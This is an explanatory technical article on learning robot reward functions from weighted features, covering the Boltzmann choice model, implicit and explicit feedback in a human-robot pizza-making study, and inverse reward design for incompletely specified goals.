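# Learning reward functions from weighted features of behaviour: implicit signals, stated goals and the limits of hand-chosen features

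## Rewards built from weighted features

In reward learning, a branch of artificial intelligence and robotics, a machine estimates what a person wants from what that person does. Engineers turned to it because objectives are hard to write down by hand. For example, a robot that carries coffee should be quick without spilling, but it is hard to say how much delay is acceptable to avoid a spill. In one long-established version, engineers give the machine a list of features, which are numbers that a program computes from a situation or a whole course of behaviour, such as the distance to an obstacle or the length of a path. The machine then has to learn only how much the person cares about each feature.

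The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of machines that learn which actions collect reward. A state describes the world at one moment, and an action is what the robot or person does in that state. A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in one run. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state. The reward is a number that scores an action in a state, with higher numbers for better actions. A trajectory's reward is the sum of the rewards at each step, and many authors give later steps less weight.

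A linear reward multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

r(s, a) = w · φ(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + … + wₙφₙ(s, a)

In this formula, s is the state, a is the action, φ (phi) is the list of features and w is the list of weights. A positive weight means more of the feature is better, and a negative weight means less is better. The weights are the same at every step, so a trajectory's total reward is the weights times its summed features.

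Suppose a robot has to carry a cup of coffee across a desk with an open laptop on it. The engineers chose two features, the length of the path in metres and the number of seconds the cup spends above the laptop. The straight path is 1 metre long and keeps the cup above the laptop for 2 seconds. The detour is 1.5 metres long and avoids the laptop. With weights of −1 for length and −4 for seconds above the laptop, the straight path scores −9 and the detour −1.5, so the robot takes the detour. If the laptop weight is −0.1 instead, the straight path scores −1.2 and the detour still scores −1.5, so the robot takes the straight path. The two paths score equally at a laptop weight of −0.25, so for this desk the robot only needs to know whether the person's laptop weight is above or below that value.

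This set-up is attractive mostly because the robot needs less human input. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) explain why in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, using a similar example with a cup and laptop. If a robot learns a reward from raw sensor data with a neural network, one demonstration of the detour fits many explanations. Perhaps the person likes curved paths in general, or cares about holding the cup upright. A short list of features rules out most of those explanations before learning starts. If the engineers picked the list well, this also helps the robot do better in situations it has not met. But the engineers must think of everything relevant in advance, which Bobu and colleagues call impossible for most real tasks.

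The other attraction of a linear reward is that people can read its weights. Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give this reason for keeping the reward linear in *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, a study in which people made pizza with a robot. The weights need careful reading because they depend on the units of the features. If an engineer measures the path in centimetres instead of metres, its weight shrinks by a factor of 100, even though the person's preferences haven't changed. Linearity is a weaker restriction than it sounds, because the features can be any function of the world. But a weighted sum can't represent one feature changing the importance of another unless an engineer adds a feature for that combination. For example, it would need an extra feature to represent that tilting the cup matters only when the cup is full.

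Inverse reinforcement learning means working backwards from behaviour to a reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed it as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They described the set of all rewards under which a given policy is optimal, and used a linear approximation of the reward where there are too many states to list. The basic difficulty of the field is that many rewards fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, fits any behaviour because it makes every behaviour optimal. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the weighted list of known features the centre of their method. They gave driving as an example of a task where people can show what they want but have trouble writing down how the different aims trade off.

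### Signals people mean to give, and signals they do not

Abbeel and Ng had an expert demonstrate the task. A demonstration is an explicit signal, which is something a person does to inform or teach the machine. Pressing a "good job" button and stating a goal are also explicit signals. Much of what people do around machines isn't meant to teach, but some of it still carries information about their preferences, and this behaviour is called an implicit signal. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a very pure example from earlier work by Rohin Shah and colleagues. A robot enters a room where it can reach a goal by crossing a carpet or following a paved path. The carpet is pristine, so the robot can infer that people have been avoiding it, even though it has seen nobody walk anywhere.

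The definition depends on the person's purpose, and AIhub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025) includes cases that are hard to classify. In one, Candon, who works on human-robot interaction at Yale, describes a robot that hands somebody an object, which the person moves to the side. Candon counts this as implicit feedback that the robot chose the wrong object for that moment, because the person is not using it now. That is right if the person only wanted a clear workspace. If the person instead looks at the robot and slides the object pointedly back towards it, the signal is explicit, but a camera records nearly the same hand movement and can't record the purpose. People also change their habits once they notice that the robot reacts, so what began as tidying up can turn into instruction.

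The other case is sarcastic praise, as when a person says "good job" to a robot that has just dropped the cheese. In her dissertation, *Robot Learning During Collaborations with Non-Expert Robot Users*, Candon (2026) does not classify speech as implicit or explicit because of examples like this one, where the words need interpretation before anyone can tell that they are negative. The test of purpose gives a clearer answer. Somebody who speaks sarcastically to the robot usually means to tell it that it did badly, so the signal is explicit, even though its literal meaning is positive. The same words muttered to a friend would be implicit. Candon describes implicit signals as ones that require interpretation because people do not necessarily intend them as teaching, and explicit ones as having clear implications for learning. These definitions assume that signals intended as teaching are also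 easy to interpret, which is often true but fails for sarcasm. A designer who takes "good job" literally because it is explicit will reward the robot for dropping the cheese.

Whether a person means to inform the machine is a separate matter from what the information is about. Some signals concern the goal, and others concern the manner of reaching it. Candon and colleagues write the total reward as a sum of two parts:

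R = R_goal + γ R_pref

The goal reward R_goal encodes the stated task, such as the recipe. The preference reward R_pref encodes how the person wants the task done, such as whether the cheese goes on before or after the vegetables, and γ sets how much the preferences count relative to the task. Explicit and implicit signals can both carry information about either reward. A person gives explicit information about the goal by naming a recipe, and about preferences by pressing "bad job" because the robot fetched the right ingredient too early. Silently starting to spread sauce on the dough implicitly reveals something about the goal, and wiping the counter after every step implicitly reveals something about preferences.

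### How likely a choice is

To learn weights from any of these signals, the robot needs an assumption that connects what a person wants to what the person does. Assuming perfect choices would be simple but brittle, because a single slip would rule out the true weights for good. Most of the field therefore uses the Boltzmann choice model. A person picks an option c from a set of options C with a probability that grows exponentially with its reward:

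P(c) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′)), with the sum running over all options c′ in C

β (beta) is the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person picks the best option more reliably. If three options are worth 1, 0 and 0, then at β = 1 the person picks the best one with probability e / (e + 1 + 1), which is about 2.72 / 4.72, or 0.58.

| β | Probability of the best option | Average reward lost |
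|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 10 | over 0.99 | under 0.001 |

At β = 0.1 the person chooses almost at random, so a robot learns almost nothing from watching one choice. At β = 10 one choice is close to proof of which option the person values most. Candon and colleagues ran their simulations at three non-zero values of β, including these two. Only the gaps between rewards affect the probabilities, so options worth 101, 100 and 100 give the same probabilities as options worth 1, 0 and 0.

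Jeon and colleagues justify the Boltzmann model by starting from Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, or settle for an option that is good enough. Many probability distributions could describe a person's choices if all we know is that they fall short of the best available reward by an average of ε. The Boltzmann distribution is the one with the highest entropy, which means it assumes nothing beyond that average. Each value of ε corresponds to exactly one β, and a larger shortfall gives a smaller β. This is a good argument for using the Boltzmann model as a default, but it isn't evidence that people choose this way. Real mistakes often follow habit or convenience, as when people repeat what they did last time or reach for the nearest container, while the model makes the probability of a choice depend only on reward.

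The probabilities also depend on how the designer counts the options, and in a real setting such as a kitchen table it is seldom obvious what the options were. If the two worthless options in the example are really one option listed twice, the chance of picking the best one at β = 1 is 0.73 instead of 0.58.

### Reading behaviour as a choice

Jeon and colleagues turned this dependence on the options into a general recipe, which they call reward-rational choice. A designer who wants a robot to learn from some new kind of behaviour specifies two things. One is the choice set, the options from which the person was choosing, whether or not anybody laid them out. The other is a grounding, written ψ (psi), which maps each option to robot behaviour. The grounding is necessary because the reward scores only trajectories, and a button press is not a trajectory. The likelihood then follows from the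 Boltzmann model:

P(c | w) ∝ exp(β r(ψ(c)))

The robot starts with a prior belief over weights and multiplies it by this likelihood, following Bayes' rule. It then gives more credence to weights that would have made the person's choice probable and less to the others. In the paper's title, "implicit" has a narrower sense than in "implicit signal" and describes a choice set that nobody shows to the person. For example, a deliberate demonstration is an explicit signal with an implicit choice set.

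A comparison is the easiest case. The robot shows two trajectories and the person picks one, so the choice set has two members and each stands for itself. If the person at the desk never errs and picks the detour over the straight path, the robot learns that 1.5w₁ ≥ w₁ + 2w₂. With w₁ fixed at −1, the laptop weight must be −0.25 or lower, the same threshold as before. A comparison divides the space of possible weights with a flat plane, and the robot rules out one side. With a finite β, the robot only lowers its belief that the weights lie on that side.

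When a person demonstrates a task, the choice set is every trajectory they could have performed. One demonstration is therefore treated as preferred to a huge number of alternatives. The sum in the denominator runs over all of them, which is usually too much to compute, so researchers approximate it, for instance by sampling. If the designer includes trajectories that the person could not physically have performed or never thought of, the robot will infer that the person preferred the demonstrated trajectory to those as well.

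Switching the robot off is informative because the person could have done nothing instead. Doing nothing grounds to the trajectory the robot was about to complete. Pressing the button grounds to the trajectory so far, followed by standing still for the remaining time. Suppose the coffee robot sets out on the straight path and the person stops it after 0.3 metres, before it reaches the laptop. Delivering the cup is worth 5, and the length weight is again −1. Stopping scores −0.3 and carrying on scores 5 − 1 + 2w₂, so a person who never errs must have a laptop weight of −2.15 or lower. This bound is much stronger than the one from the comparison, because the person gave up the coffee to protect the laptop.

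In the same example, the inferred reward depends heavily on the grounding. If the person reacts a second late and the robot freezes with the cup above the laptop, the "standing still" trajectory keeps the cup there longer than carrying on would have. The model therefore treats the stop as evidence that the person likes having coffee above the laptop. A designer who notices the problem can fix it by grounding "off" to what the person expected to happen next, such as the robot lifting the cup away.

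Each kind of behaviour gives a likelihood over the same weights, so a robot can combine them by multiplying the likelihoods, provided that the signals are independent given the weights. Each kind can have its own β. Jeon and colleagues point out that the person's choice between kinds of feedback is also informative, since somebody who hits the off switch has decided against a gentle correction.

The recipe also lets researchers compare how much different signals reveal about the reward. Jeon and colleagues simulated grid worlds of 25 by 25 cells, in which the features were the three colour values of each cell, and averaged the results over 50 different true rewards. Demonstrations narrowed the possible weights fastest at first, but comparisons were more useful later, for fine-tuning. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*,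 found a similar pattern. With a budget of five queries, demonstrations left the smallest region of possible weights and emergency stops the largest. With unlimited queries, comparisons narrowed the region more than demonstrations did, because they can rank any trajectory against any other, including bad ones that no competent person would demonstrate. Both analyses treat every choice as a hard constraint, as if people never made mistakes, so they don't show how far the ranking holds for real, distracted people.

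### What choices cannot reveal

Two blind spots follow from the mathematics, however many choices the robot observes.

A choice gives no information about the weight of a feature that has the same value in every option. Suppose the desk example has a third feature, the average tilt of the cup, which is 5 degrees on both paths. Each option's score then contains the term 5w₃, so the factor exp(5βw₃) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, and it cancels. The probability of choosing the detour is the same whether the person cares a great deal about tilt or not at all. In the version of Larian and colleagues, where β goes to infinity, a choice constrains the weights only through the difference between two lists of summed features, so a feature with a difference of zero drops out.

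Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world that has a rug in it, where the three weights are for going on the rug, getting the rug dirty and reaching a goal. A person compares two paths to the goal, one across the rug and one around it. Choosing the path around the rug rules out all the weights under which walking on the rug is good, but it does not show whether the goal is worth reaching, because both paths end there. A demonstration of the same path does show this, because its choice set includes paths that never reach the goal. So what the robot can learn depends on the set of alternatives as much as on the behaviour.

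More data of the same sort does not help. Larian and colleagues show that even unlimited feedback in a single environment can leave the reward ambiguous, because some differences in features never arise there. A robot trained on a desk without a laptop will have no idea what to do about laptops, and the remedy is another desk. (A feature that is missing from the list altogether is a worse problem, since no change of desk will reveal its weight.)

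Choices also can't reveal the scale of the weights, because β and the weights appear in the choice model only as a product, β times w. For example, one person at the original desk, with no tilt feature, might have weights of −1 for length and −0.5 for the laptop, and a β of 2. Another might have weights of −2 and −1, and a β of 1. The second person cares twice as much about both features but chooses less carefully. Both take the detour with probability 0.73, and their probabilities would match at every other desk too, so no record of their choices, however long, can tell them apart. If β can be negative, choices don't reveal the sign of the weights either, because a person who reliably picks what they dislike looks exactly like a person with the opposite tastes.

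This is harmless for a robot that only has to find the best trajectory, because doubling every weight doesn't change the ranking of trajectories. Researchers usually choose the scale by convention. Jeon and colleagues fix the length of the weight vector at 1 in their grid-world experiments, and others fix β. The convention matters when somebody reads the size of a weight as a measure of how strongly a person feels, compares two people's weights, or weighs the learned preferences against a goal reward with its own scale.

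When the robot already knows the goal reward, and the options differ in how far they advance the goal, the person's reliability in pursuing the goal determines β, which then fixes the size of the preference weights. Researchers can also calibrate β on a known preference. In the pizza study, Candon first fitted separate β values for each participant's actions and button presses on a practice pizza with a simple preference, then estimated weights from the pizzas that followed. This assumes people were as careful on the real pizzas as on the practice one.

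## Making pizza with a robot

The pizza study tested whether a robot can learn what a person wants partly by watching them cook. Candon and colleagues call their method PIE, short for Preference learning from Implicit and Explicit feedback. The robot fetches ingredients from storage and puts them on a shared workspace, and the person adds them to the pizza or sends them back. Both know the recipe, which might be sauce, cheese, pepperoni, mushrooms and olives, but only the person knows how they would like the two of them to make it.

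The explicit signals are presses of two buttons, one for acceptable robot behaviour and one for unacceptable. The implicit signals are the person's own moves with the ingredients. Candon wanted both because, as she told AIhub, people in an earlier experiment were usually too busy playing Space Invaders to give a robot feedback by pressing buttons. A robot can still observe a person's actions when the person is too busy to teach it.

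### A reward for two workers

PIE uses the combined reward R_goal + γ R_pref, where γ is the weight on preferences. In many reinforcement learning papers, γ is instead the discount on later rewards. The goal reward is highest when the robot moves a topping that belongs on the pizza from storage to the workspace, or when the person adds one. The robot knows the goal reward, γ and all the features, so it has to learn only the feature weights.

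The preference reward has a part for the robot's action a_R and a part for the human's action a_H:

R_pref = w · φ_R(s, a_R) + w · φ_H(s, a_H)

The feature lists φ_R and φ_H are different functions because the robot and the person do different things, but both use the same weights w. If the person cares about cheese going on before sauce, the same weight raises the reward for the person adding cheese first and for the robot fetching it first. The robot can therefore learn about its own job from the person's behaviour. The designers have to decide in advance which robot actions count as similar to which human ones.

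There are eight features:

- Six describe the order of ingredients, with one feature for each ordering preference. One such preference is cheese before sauce.
- Two describe crowding. Together they encode whether the person wants at most one ingredient on the shared workspace at a time, at most two, or up to four.

It makes sense to measure the order in which people add ingredients. In the AIhub interview, Candon gives the example of cheese, which some people put on top so that it goes crispy and others put under the meat and vegetables so that it melts.

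One term of this reward depends only on the robot's action and the other only on the person's, so no choice of weights can express a preference about the two together, such as wanting the robot to keep its arm still while the person spreads the sauce. Candon and colleagues also assume that the preferences never conflict with the recipe.

### From an action to two sets

PIE turns every signal into a set of accepted actions and a set of rejected ones, a method it takes from *INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2022). The robot in *INQUIRE* can ask its teacher for a demonstration, a comparison, a correction or a yes-or-no judgement, and it picks the question expected to be most informative. The pizza robot doesn't ask questions, but it interprets what people do in nearly the same way.

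When the person adds cheese, the accepted set contains only "add cheese", and the rejected set contains everything else the person could have done at that moment. A "good job" press puts the robot's last action in the accepted set and all its other possible actions in the rejected set. A "bad job" press swaps the two sets. If the person presses nothing, the robot records no explicit signal.

The Boltzmann choice model then gives the probability of the accepted set:

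P(accepted | w) = Σ B(a) over accepted actions / Σ B(a) over all available actions

B(a) = exp(β (R_goal(s, a) + γ w · φ(s, a)))

B uses the person's goal reward and features for the person's own actions, and the robot's for button presses. Each kind of signal has its own β.

To see how much the robot learns from each signal, suppose that β and γ are both 1 and that every available action helps the recipe equally. The only feature is "cheese first", which equals 1 for adding or fetching cheese and 0 otherwise. The robot compares weights of +1 and −1 for this feature. In the two button cases, it could have fetched cheese, sauce or mushrooms.

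| What the person does | Probability if the weight is +1 | Probability if it is −1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds cheese when sauce was also available | 0.731 | 0.269 | 2.7 |
| Presses "bad job" after the robot fetches sauce | 0.788 | 0.578 | 1.4 |
| Presses "good job" after the robot fetches cheese | 0.576 | 0.155 | 3.7 |

All three signals favour +1, but the "bad job" press favours it only weakly. It implies that another action would have been better, but one of the other two, fetching mushrooms, also lacks the feature. The gap widens as the robot gets more options. With ten possible actions, only one of them fetching cheese, a "bad job" for sauce favours +1 by a factor of 1.02, while a "good job" for cheese favours it by a factor of 5.9. So a person who presses a button only when something goes wrong will teach this robot very little.

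The high value of "good job" depends on treating each press of the button as a choice of the robot's action over the alternatives. Somebody who approves of the robot fetching sauce may think that mushrooms would have been just as good, but PIE treats the press as a choice of sauce over mushrooms. Fitzgerald and colleagues used the same rule, although their simulated teachers approved of any option whose reward reached a threshold. Such a teacher can approve of several options in turn, and the robot would learn from each press that the others were worse.

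The goal reward keeps the robot from mistaking the recipe for a preference. Suppose the pizza has no cheese on it, so adding sauce is worth 5 more than adding cheese, and the person adds sauce. A robot that ignored the recipe would count this as evidence against "cheese first" by a factor of 2.7. With the goal reward, the person would almost certainly have added sauce whichever weight was true, so the factor drops to 1.02. PIE takes the recipe as certain, while other systems treat a stated goal as evidence that may be incomplete.

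The ingredients the robot brings also limit what it can learn. If only the sauce has arrived, the person can add it or send it back. The feature "cheese first" is 0 for both actions, so its weight cancels out, as the cup's tilt did at the desk. The robot learns about order from the person's actions mainly when two or more ingredients are within reach.

### Climbing towards the weights

The robot multiplies the probabilities of everything it has recorded and looks for the weights that make the product largest. In the example, all three signals together favour +1 over −1 by a factor of about 14. The search uses gradient ascent, which repeatedly nudges the weights in the direction that raises the logarithm of the product fastest. Each recorded signal contributes a push:

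βγ × (average features of the accepted actions − average features of all available actions)

In the averages, each action counts in proportion to the probability that the current weights predict for it. When the person picks cheese over sauce and the current weight is 0, the accepted average is 1 and the overall average is 0.5, so the push is +0.5. The push falls to 0.27 at a weight of 1 and 0.05 at a weight of 3. It never reaches zero, so the weight would keep growing if a person always chose cheese first. A practical program therefore has to limit the weight or stop updating it at some point.

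PIE runs this climb from many random starting points at once. After each new signal, every sampled weight vector continues from its current position, which saves time because the record keeps growing. The robot's estimate is the average of the samples. Candon and colleagues call the collection of samples a belief, but it isn't a posterior from Bayes' rule, because all the samples move uphill. If samples still differ on a weight after a long climb, it is usually because no signal has affected that weight. The spread therefore shows which weights the robot has learned nothing about, but not how sure it should be about the others.

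### A hundred simulated cooks

Candon and colleagues first tried PIE on 100 simulated collaborations of ten pizzas each, drawing each simulated person's true preferences at random. The simulated people chose their own actions according to the Boltzmann model. After every robot action, they pressed a "good job" button if it was the best action available and a "bad job" button otherwise, always without error. The robot followed only the recipe, so what it learned did not affect its actions.

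Weight error is the Euclidean distance between the estimated and true weights. After ten pizzas, it averaged 0.25 when the robot used button presses alone, 0.24 when it used the person's actions alone and 0.15 when it used both. The advantage of using both was statistically significant.

The near-tie between buttons and actions is misleading because the averages include a setting in which the robot gave the button presses too little weight. The averages cover three values of β (0.1, 1 and 10), which set both how carefully the person acted and how carefully the robot assumed the person acted and pressed buttons. The presses were in fact perfect, but at 0.1 the robot treated them as almost random, and its error with buttons alone was 0.44. The published averages imply that with β at 1 or 10, the error was about 0.16 for buttons alone and 0.22 for actions alone.

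The case for combining the two still holds after this correction. Using both gave errors of 0.08 and 0.09 at those settings, significantly lower than anything else in the experiment. But this result is for people who comment on everything the robot does and are always right.

### When the robot assumes the wrong beta

In a second set of simulations, Candon and colleagues tested what happens when the robot is wrong about how carefully people choose. Simulated people chose their actions with a β of either 1 or 10, and the robot assumed one of these two values. Assuming the wrong β for actions raised the final error significantly, most of all when the true β was 1 and the robot assumed 10. The β assumed for button presses mattered less, with an average error of 0.10 when the robot assumed 10 and 0.12 when it assumed 1.

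In the single-feature example, a person with a weight of +1 and a β of 1 adds cheese before sauce 73 per cent of the time. A robot that assumes a β of 10 would predict that someone with that weight does so almost every time. To fit the observed 73 per cent, it has to estimate the weight at 0.1, wrongly inferring that the person hardly cares about the order.

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found the same danger in small grid worlds, where overestimating β did much more harm than underestimating it. They proved that the probability the model gives to a person's poor choice under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. Suppose the person in the pizza example wants to add the cheese first but absent-mindedly adds the sauce. That slip counts against the true weight by a factor of 2.7 if the assumed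 β is 1, and by a factor of about 22,000 if it is 10. Later choices can correct the error, but a robot that has seen only a few choices may be very confident in the wrong weight.

Ghosal and colleagues are less convincing on why a low β is safe. They state that if a person never errs, the true reward is among the best-fitting ones, whatever β the robot assumes. But their proof leaves out the denominator of the choice model, which also depends on the reward. In the example, a weight of +2 makes adding cheese more probable than the true weight of +1 does, at any β above zero. Their advice to underestimate β when in doubt therefore rests mainly on the simulations, in which underestimates did little harm.

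Ghosal and colleagues' better remedy is to measure β. They gave each simulated person four known rewards to pursue, collected five pieces of feedback on each, and chose the β that fitted best. Robots using this value learned about as well as robots given the true one. Candon and colleagues did something similar with the practice pizza, but with one simple preference and little behaviour to fit. If a participant makes no mistakes on a short practice run, a higher β always fits better, so the estimate has no upper limit. That would push the robot towards overestimating β, which is the more harmful error.

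### Twenty-one people

For the real study, Candon and colleagues recruited 21 adults, 16 of them students, for sessions of about 45 minutes. A robot arm moved ingredients in clear plastic containers, while a small table-top robot called Shutter spoke to the participants and occasionally reminded them to give feedback. After the practice pizza, each participant heard about a set of possible preferences, picked one, and talked through hypothetical situations with the experimenter to check that they had understood it. They then made three pizzas with the robot.

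The researchers estimated the weights afterwards from the recorded data. They calculated the weight error and how often a robot using those weights would depart from the best action for the participant's chosen preference.

| Signals used | Weight error | Conflicting robot actions |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.849 | 36.4% |
| Person's actions only | 0.911 | 33.3% |
| Button presses only | 1.005 | 46.6% |

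These results are weak evidence for combining signals. The overall test for a difference in weight error gave p = 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold. Button presses alone did significantly worse than the average of the three conditions (p = 0.037), but the researchers did not compare the conditions with each other directly. So the study gives some support for adding the person's actions to the buttons, but almost none for adding the buttons to the person's actions. On conflicting actions, which matter more to somebody standing next to the robot, the person's actions alone did three percentage points better than the combination, but the standard errors are around six or seven points, so the gap could easily be chance. Candon and colleagues ask readers to treat the findings with caution.

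The ranking of the two single signals also changed. By the estimate above, buttons beat actions in simulation as long as the robot gave them reasonable weight, but with real people buttons came last. This is probably because real people press less often and less reliably than the simulated ones, who never missed a turn. In her dissertation, Candon lists when people choose to give a robot feedback as an open problem, and says that trying to simulate it made the gap in knowledge obvious. She also says the quality of feedback is hard to judge during a continuous task, because there is no definite question for the person to get right or wrong.

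The learning happened after the sessions, so nobody in the study worked with a robot that had adapted to them. The study therefore couldn't show whether people would notice the improvement or act differently once the robot's behaviour changed.

Choosing preferences from a prepared list causes a more basic problem. It gave the researchers a true answer to compare with their estimates, which is hard to get for real people in any other way. But it also ensured that the eight features covered everything the participants were supposed to care about. The study therefore measures how well PIE recovers a preference picked from the researchers' list, and could not have revealed a missing feature.

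Outside the laboratory, people would have many preferences that the listed features don't measure. Candon says in the AIhub interview that some people clean up as they cook and others leave the dishes until the end, but no feature in the list measures tidiness. A tidy person might send containers back as soon as possible. The closest features are the two on crowding, so the robot would probably conclude that the person wants at most one ingredient on the workspace. This might do no harm for that pizza, but the robot would then hold back the cheese from someone who would have liked all four ingredients in front of them, as long as the empty containers were removed. A fairer test would let people cook as they like and check whether the weights from their first pizzas predict what they do on later ones. Candon and colleagues suggest that future robots could learn the features as well as their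 weights.

People may also change how they want to work with a robot, even within one interaction, as Candon (2025) notes in *Towards Better Robot Learners*. PIE keeps every signal it has received and counts old ones as much as new ones. If someone switches from cheese first to sauce first after the second pizza, the robot will need about as many new choices as it had old ones before it changes its estimate.

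### One set of weights for two cooks

Shared weights make sense for the order of ingredients, because a person who adds cheese first would benefit from a robot that fetches it first. They make less sense for deciding who does what. Candon told AIhub that she loves to cook and would like a robot to do little more than wash up while she does, but somebody who hates cooking might want the robot to do all of it. If the list had a feature for cooking, the robot would see Candon cooking with enthusiasm, give cooking a large positive weight, apply that weight to its own actions, and take over the cooking.

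PIE's defenders can reply that designers could make features specific to each role. One feature could measure cooking by the person and another cooking by the robot, each with its own weight, and the formula for the reward would stay the same. The robot could then represent Candon's wishes correctly. But it could no longer learn anything about the weight on its own cooking by watching her cook, because that feature is zero for everything she does. Her behaviour would therefore not help in the case that caused the trouble, and the robot would have to rely on the buttons.

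A more sophisticated set of features can have the same problem. Suppose one feature equals 1 whenever either partner cooks, with weight w₁, and another equals 1 when the person cooks and −1 when the robot does, with weight w₂. Washing up scores 0 on both. The reward is then w₁ + w₂ when the person cooks and w₁ − w₂ when the robot does. A person with weights of 2 and 0 would be delighted for the robot to cook, while a person with weights of 0 and 2 would want it to keep out. Both get a reward of 2 from cooking themselves, so they cook equally often, and the robot can't work out which of them it is working for, however long it watches.

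The designers therefore have to decide, before the robot meets anybody, whether each thing a person does is an example for the robot to follow or a job to leave to the person. This is hard because the right answer differs between people. Candon and colleagues avoid the issue by fixing the roles. The robot in their study only fetches and the person only assembles, so neither can take over the other's job. This makes shared weights reasonable for their pizzas, but the experiment didn't test them on jobs that either partner could do, where they are most doubtful.

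In *Learning Human Contribution Preferences in Collaborative Human-Robot Tasks*, Zhao, Simmons and Admoni (2023) focus on who does which part of a task. Their reward is the sum of a task reward, a reward for the person's own actions and a reward for the robot's own actions. The robot knows the task and its own reward and has to learn the person's. In their example, a robot helps unload a dishwasher with somebody who doesn't trust it with glass. When the person reaches for the glasses, the robot infers that they value doing this part themselves, and it unloads the plates and cutlery. This robot would handle Candon's kitchen better than one that uses shared weights, because it treats her cooking as a sign of what she wants to do herself.

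Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this method can't represent a person's wishes about what the robot does, because the person's reward depends only on their own actions. In the dishwasher example, the robot interprets the person's distrust of its grip as a liking for handling glass. If the person leaves and isn't coming back to finish, nothing in the learned reward will stop the robot from picking up the glasses.

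The evidence for the method is also thin. In a pilot study, five people used a computer interface to clear objects with a simulated robot arm. In the final round, teams using two versions of the method got 86 and 72 per cent of the best possible reward, compared with 62 and 48 per cent for two existing methods. Zhao and colleagues ran no statistical tests because the group was so small. In their simulations, the results depended heavily on whether the simulated person reasoned as the robot expected. The new method assumes that people act as if the robot will make the best matching move. When the simulated people acted to teach the robot, an existing method designed for such teachers did better.

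Research on learning preferences about a whole team predates the pizza study. Munzer, Toussaint and Lopes (2017), in *Preference Learning on the Execution of Collaborative Human-Robot Tasks*, modelled which division of activities a person prefers when working with a robot helper. PIE adds a set of shared weights that lets ordinary human actions count as evidence about the robot's job.

If the robot can't tell from watching who should cook, it can ask. A robot built by Fitzgerald and colleagues could show the person one plan in which it cooks and another in which it washes up, and their choice would show which kind of cook they are. In most of the simulated problems on which the researchers tested INQUIRE, the robot first requested a demonstration and then asked mostly for comparisons. When they assigned a penalty to each kind of question, it asked more yes-or-no questions, which had a low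 penalty. Every teacher in those tests was a program that answered as well as it could, and the robot assumed a β of 20 for all kinds of answer, so the results don't show how well this would work with a person making pizza.

Questions also take up the time that implicit signals were supposed to save. Vats, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning*, address this by planning over a whole series of tasks. Their robot chooses among questions about skills, questions about preferences and requests for help, and tries to minimise the person's total effort. Asking who cooks would be easy to justify on that basis, since the answer may hold for every later meal.

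## When the stated goal is incomplete

The pizza robot treats the recipe as certain and complete. That is reasonable for a recipe, but most instructions leave things out. People who send a robot to the door seldom tell it not to break the vase on the way, and a robot that takes the instruction literally gives the vase a weight of zero. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built two systems that treat the stated goal as incomplete. In one, the robot considers which environment the designer had in mind when writing the weights. In the other, it looks for clues in how people have left the room.

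### A designer who forgot about lava

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, imagine an engineer who writes the reward weights for a robot that has to reach a target. She expects dirt paths and grass lawns, so she rewards reaching the target quickly and penalises driving on grass. Once deployed, the robot encounters lava. If it optimises her weights literally, it will drive through the lava whenever that is the shortest route.

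Inverse reward design rests on an assumption about how engineers work. They try out weights in the environment they expect, called the training environment, and adjust them until the robot behaves well there. The final weights are therefore good evidence of how Alice wants the robot to behave in that environment. Let w be the weights she truly cares about and v the weights she wrote down. F(v) is the list of summed features that the robot would collect, on average, by following v in the training environment. The probability that Alice writes v is then:

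P(v | w) ∝ exp(β w · F(v))

This is the Boltzmann choice model again, with β measuring how good Alice is at designing rewards. In the terms of Jeon and colleagues, the choice set is all the weights she could have written, and the grounding maps each of them to the behaviour it would produce. Bayes' rule turns the formula around:

P(w | v) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w · F(v)) / Σ exp(β w · F(v′)), with the sum running over all weights v′ that Alice could have written

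The training environment contains no lava, so the lava feature in F is zero whatever Alice writes. The true lava weight cancels out, as the cup's tilt did at the desk, and the robot's belief about it doesn't change. The robot therefore doesn't treat the zero in Alice's reward as evidence about lava. Oddly, if Alice did think of lava and wrote −100 without testing it, the robot would ignore that warning too, because the reward produces the same behaviour in the training environment.

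The sum in the denominator takes a lot of computation because the robot has to solve a planning problem to find F(v′) for every possible v′. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two shortcuts. One sums over a random sample of weights. The other sums over trajectories instead of weights, which turns the problem into ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The robot treats the problem as if Alice had given it β demonstrations with feature totals F(v), so a higher β, which represents more trust in her as a designer, counts as more demonstrations.

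*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) instead treats the stated reward as independent of the environment once the true reward is given, so its model doesn't represent a designer who tunes the weights to one environment.

### Planning for the worst weight

A robot that maximises expected reward can still drive through lava when it is unsure how lava affects the reward. Suppose every run lasts ten steps, and each step before the robot reaches the target scores −1. The straight route takes six steps, one of them across lava, and the detour takes all ten. The robot considers lava weights of −10, 0 and +10 equally likely. These average out to 0, so the expected score is −6 for the straight route and −10 for the detour, and the robot takes the straight route.

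Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore made the robot plan for the worst case. It samples sets of weights from its belief and judges each route by its lowest score under any of them. The straight route now scores −16 and the detour still scores −10, so the robot takes the detour.

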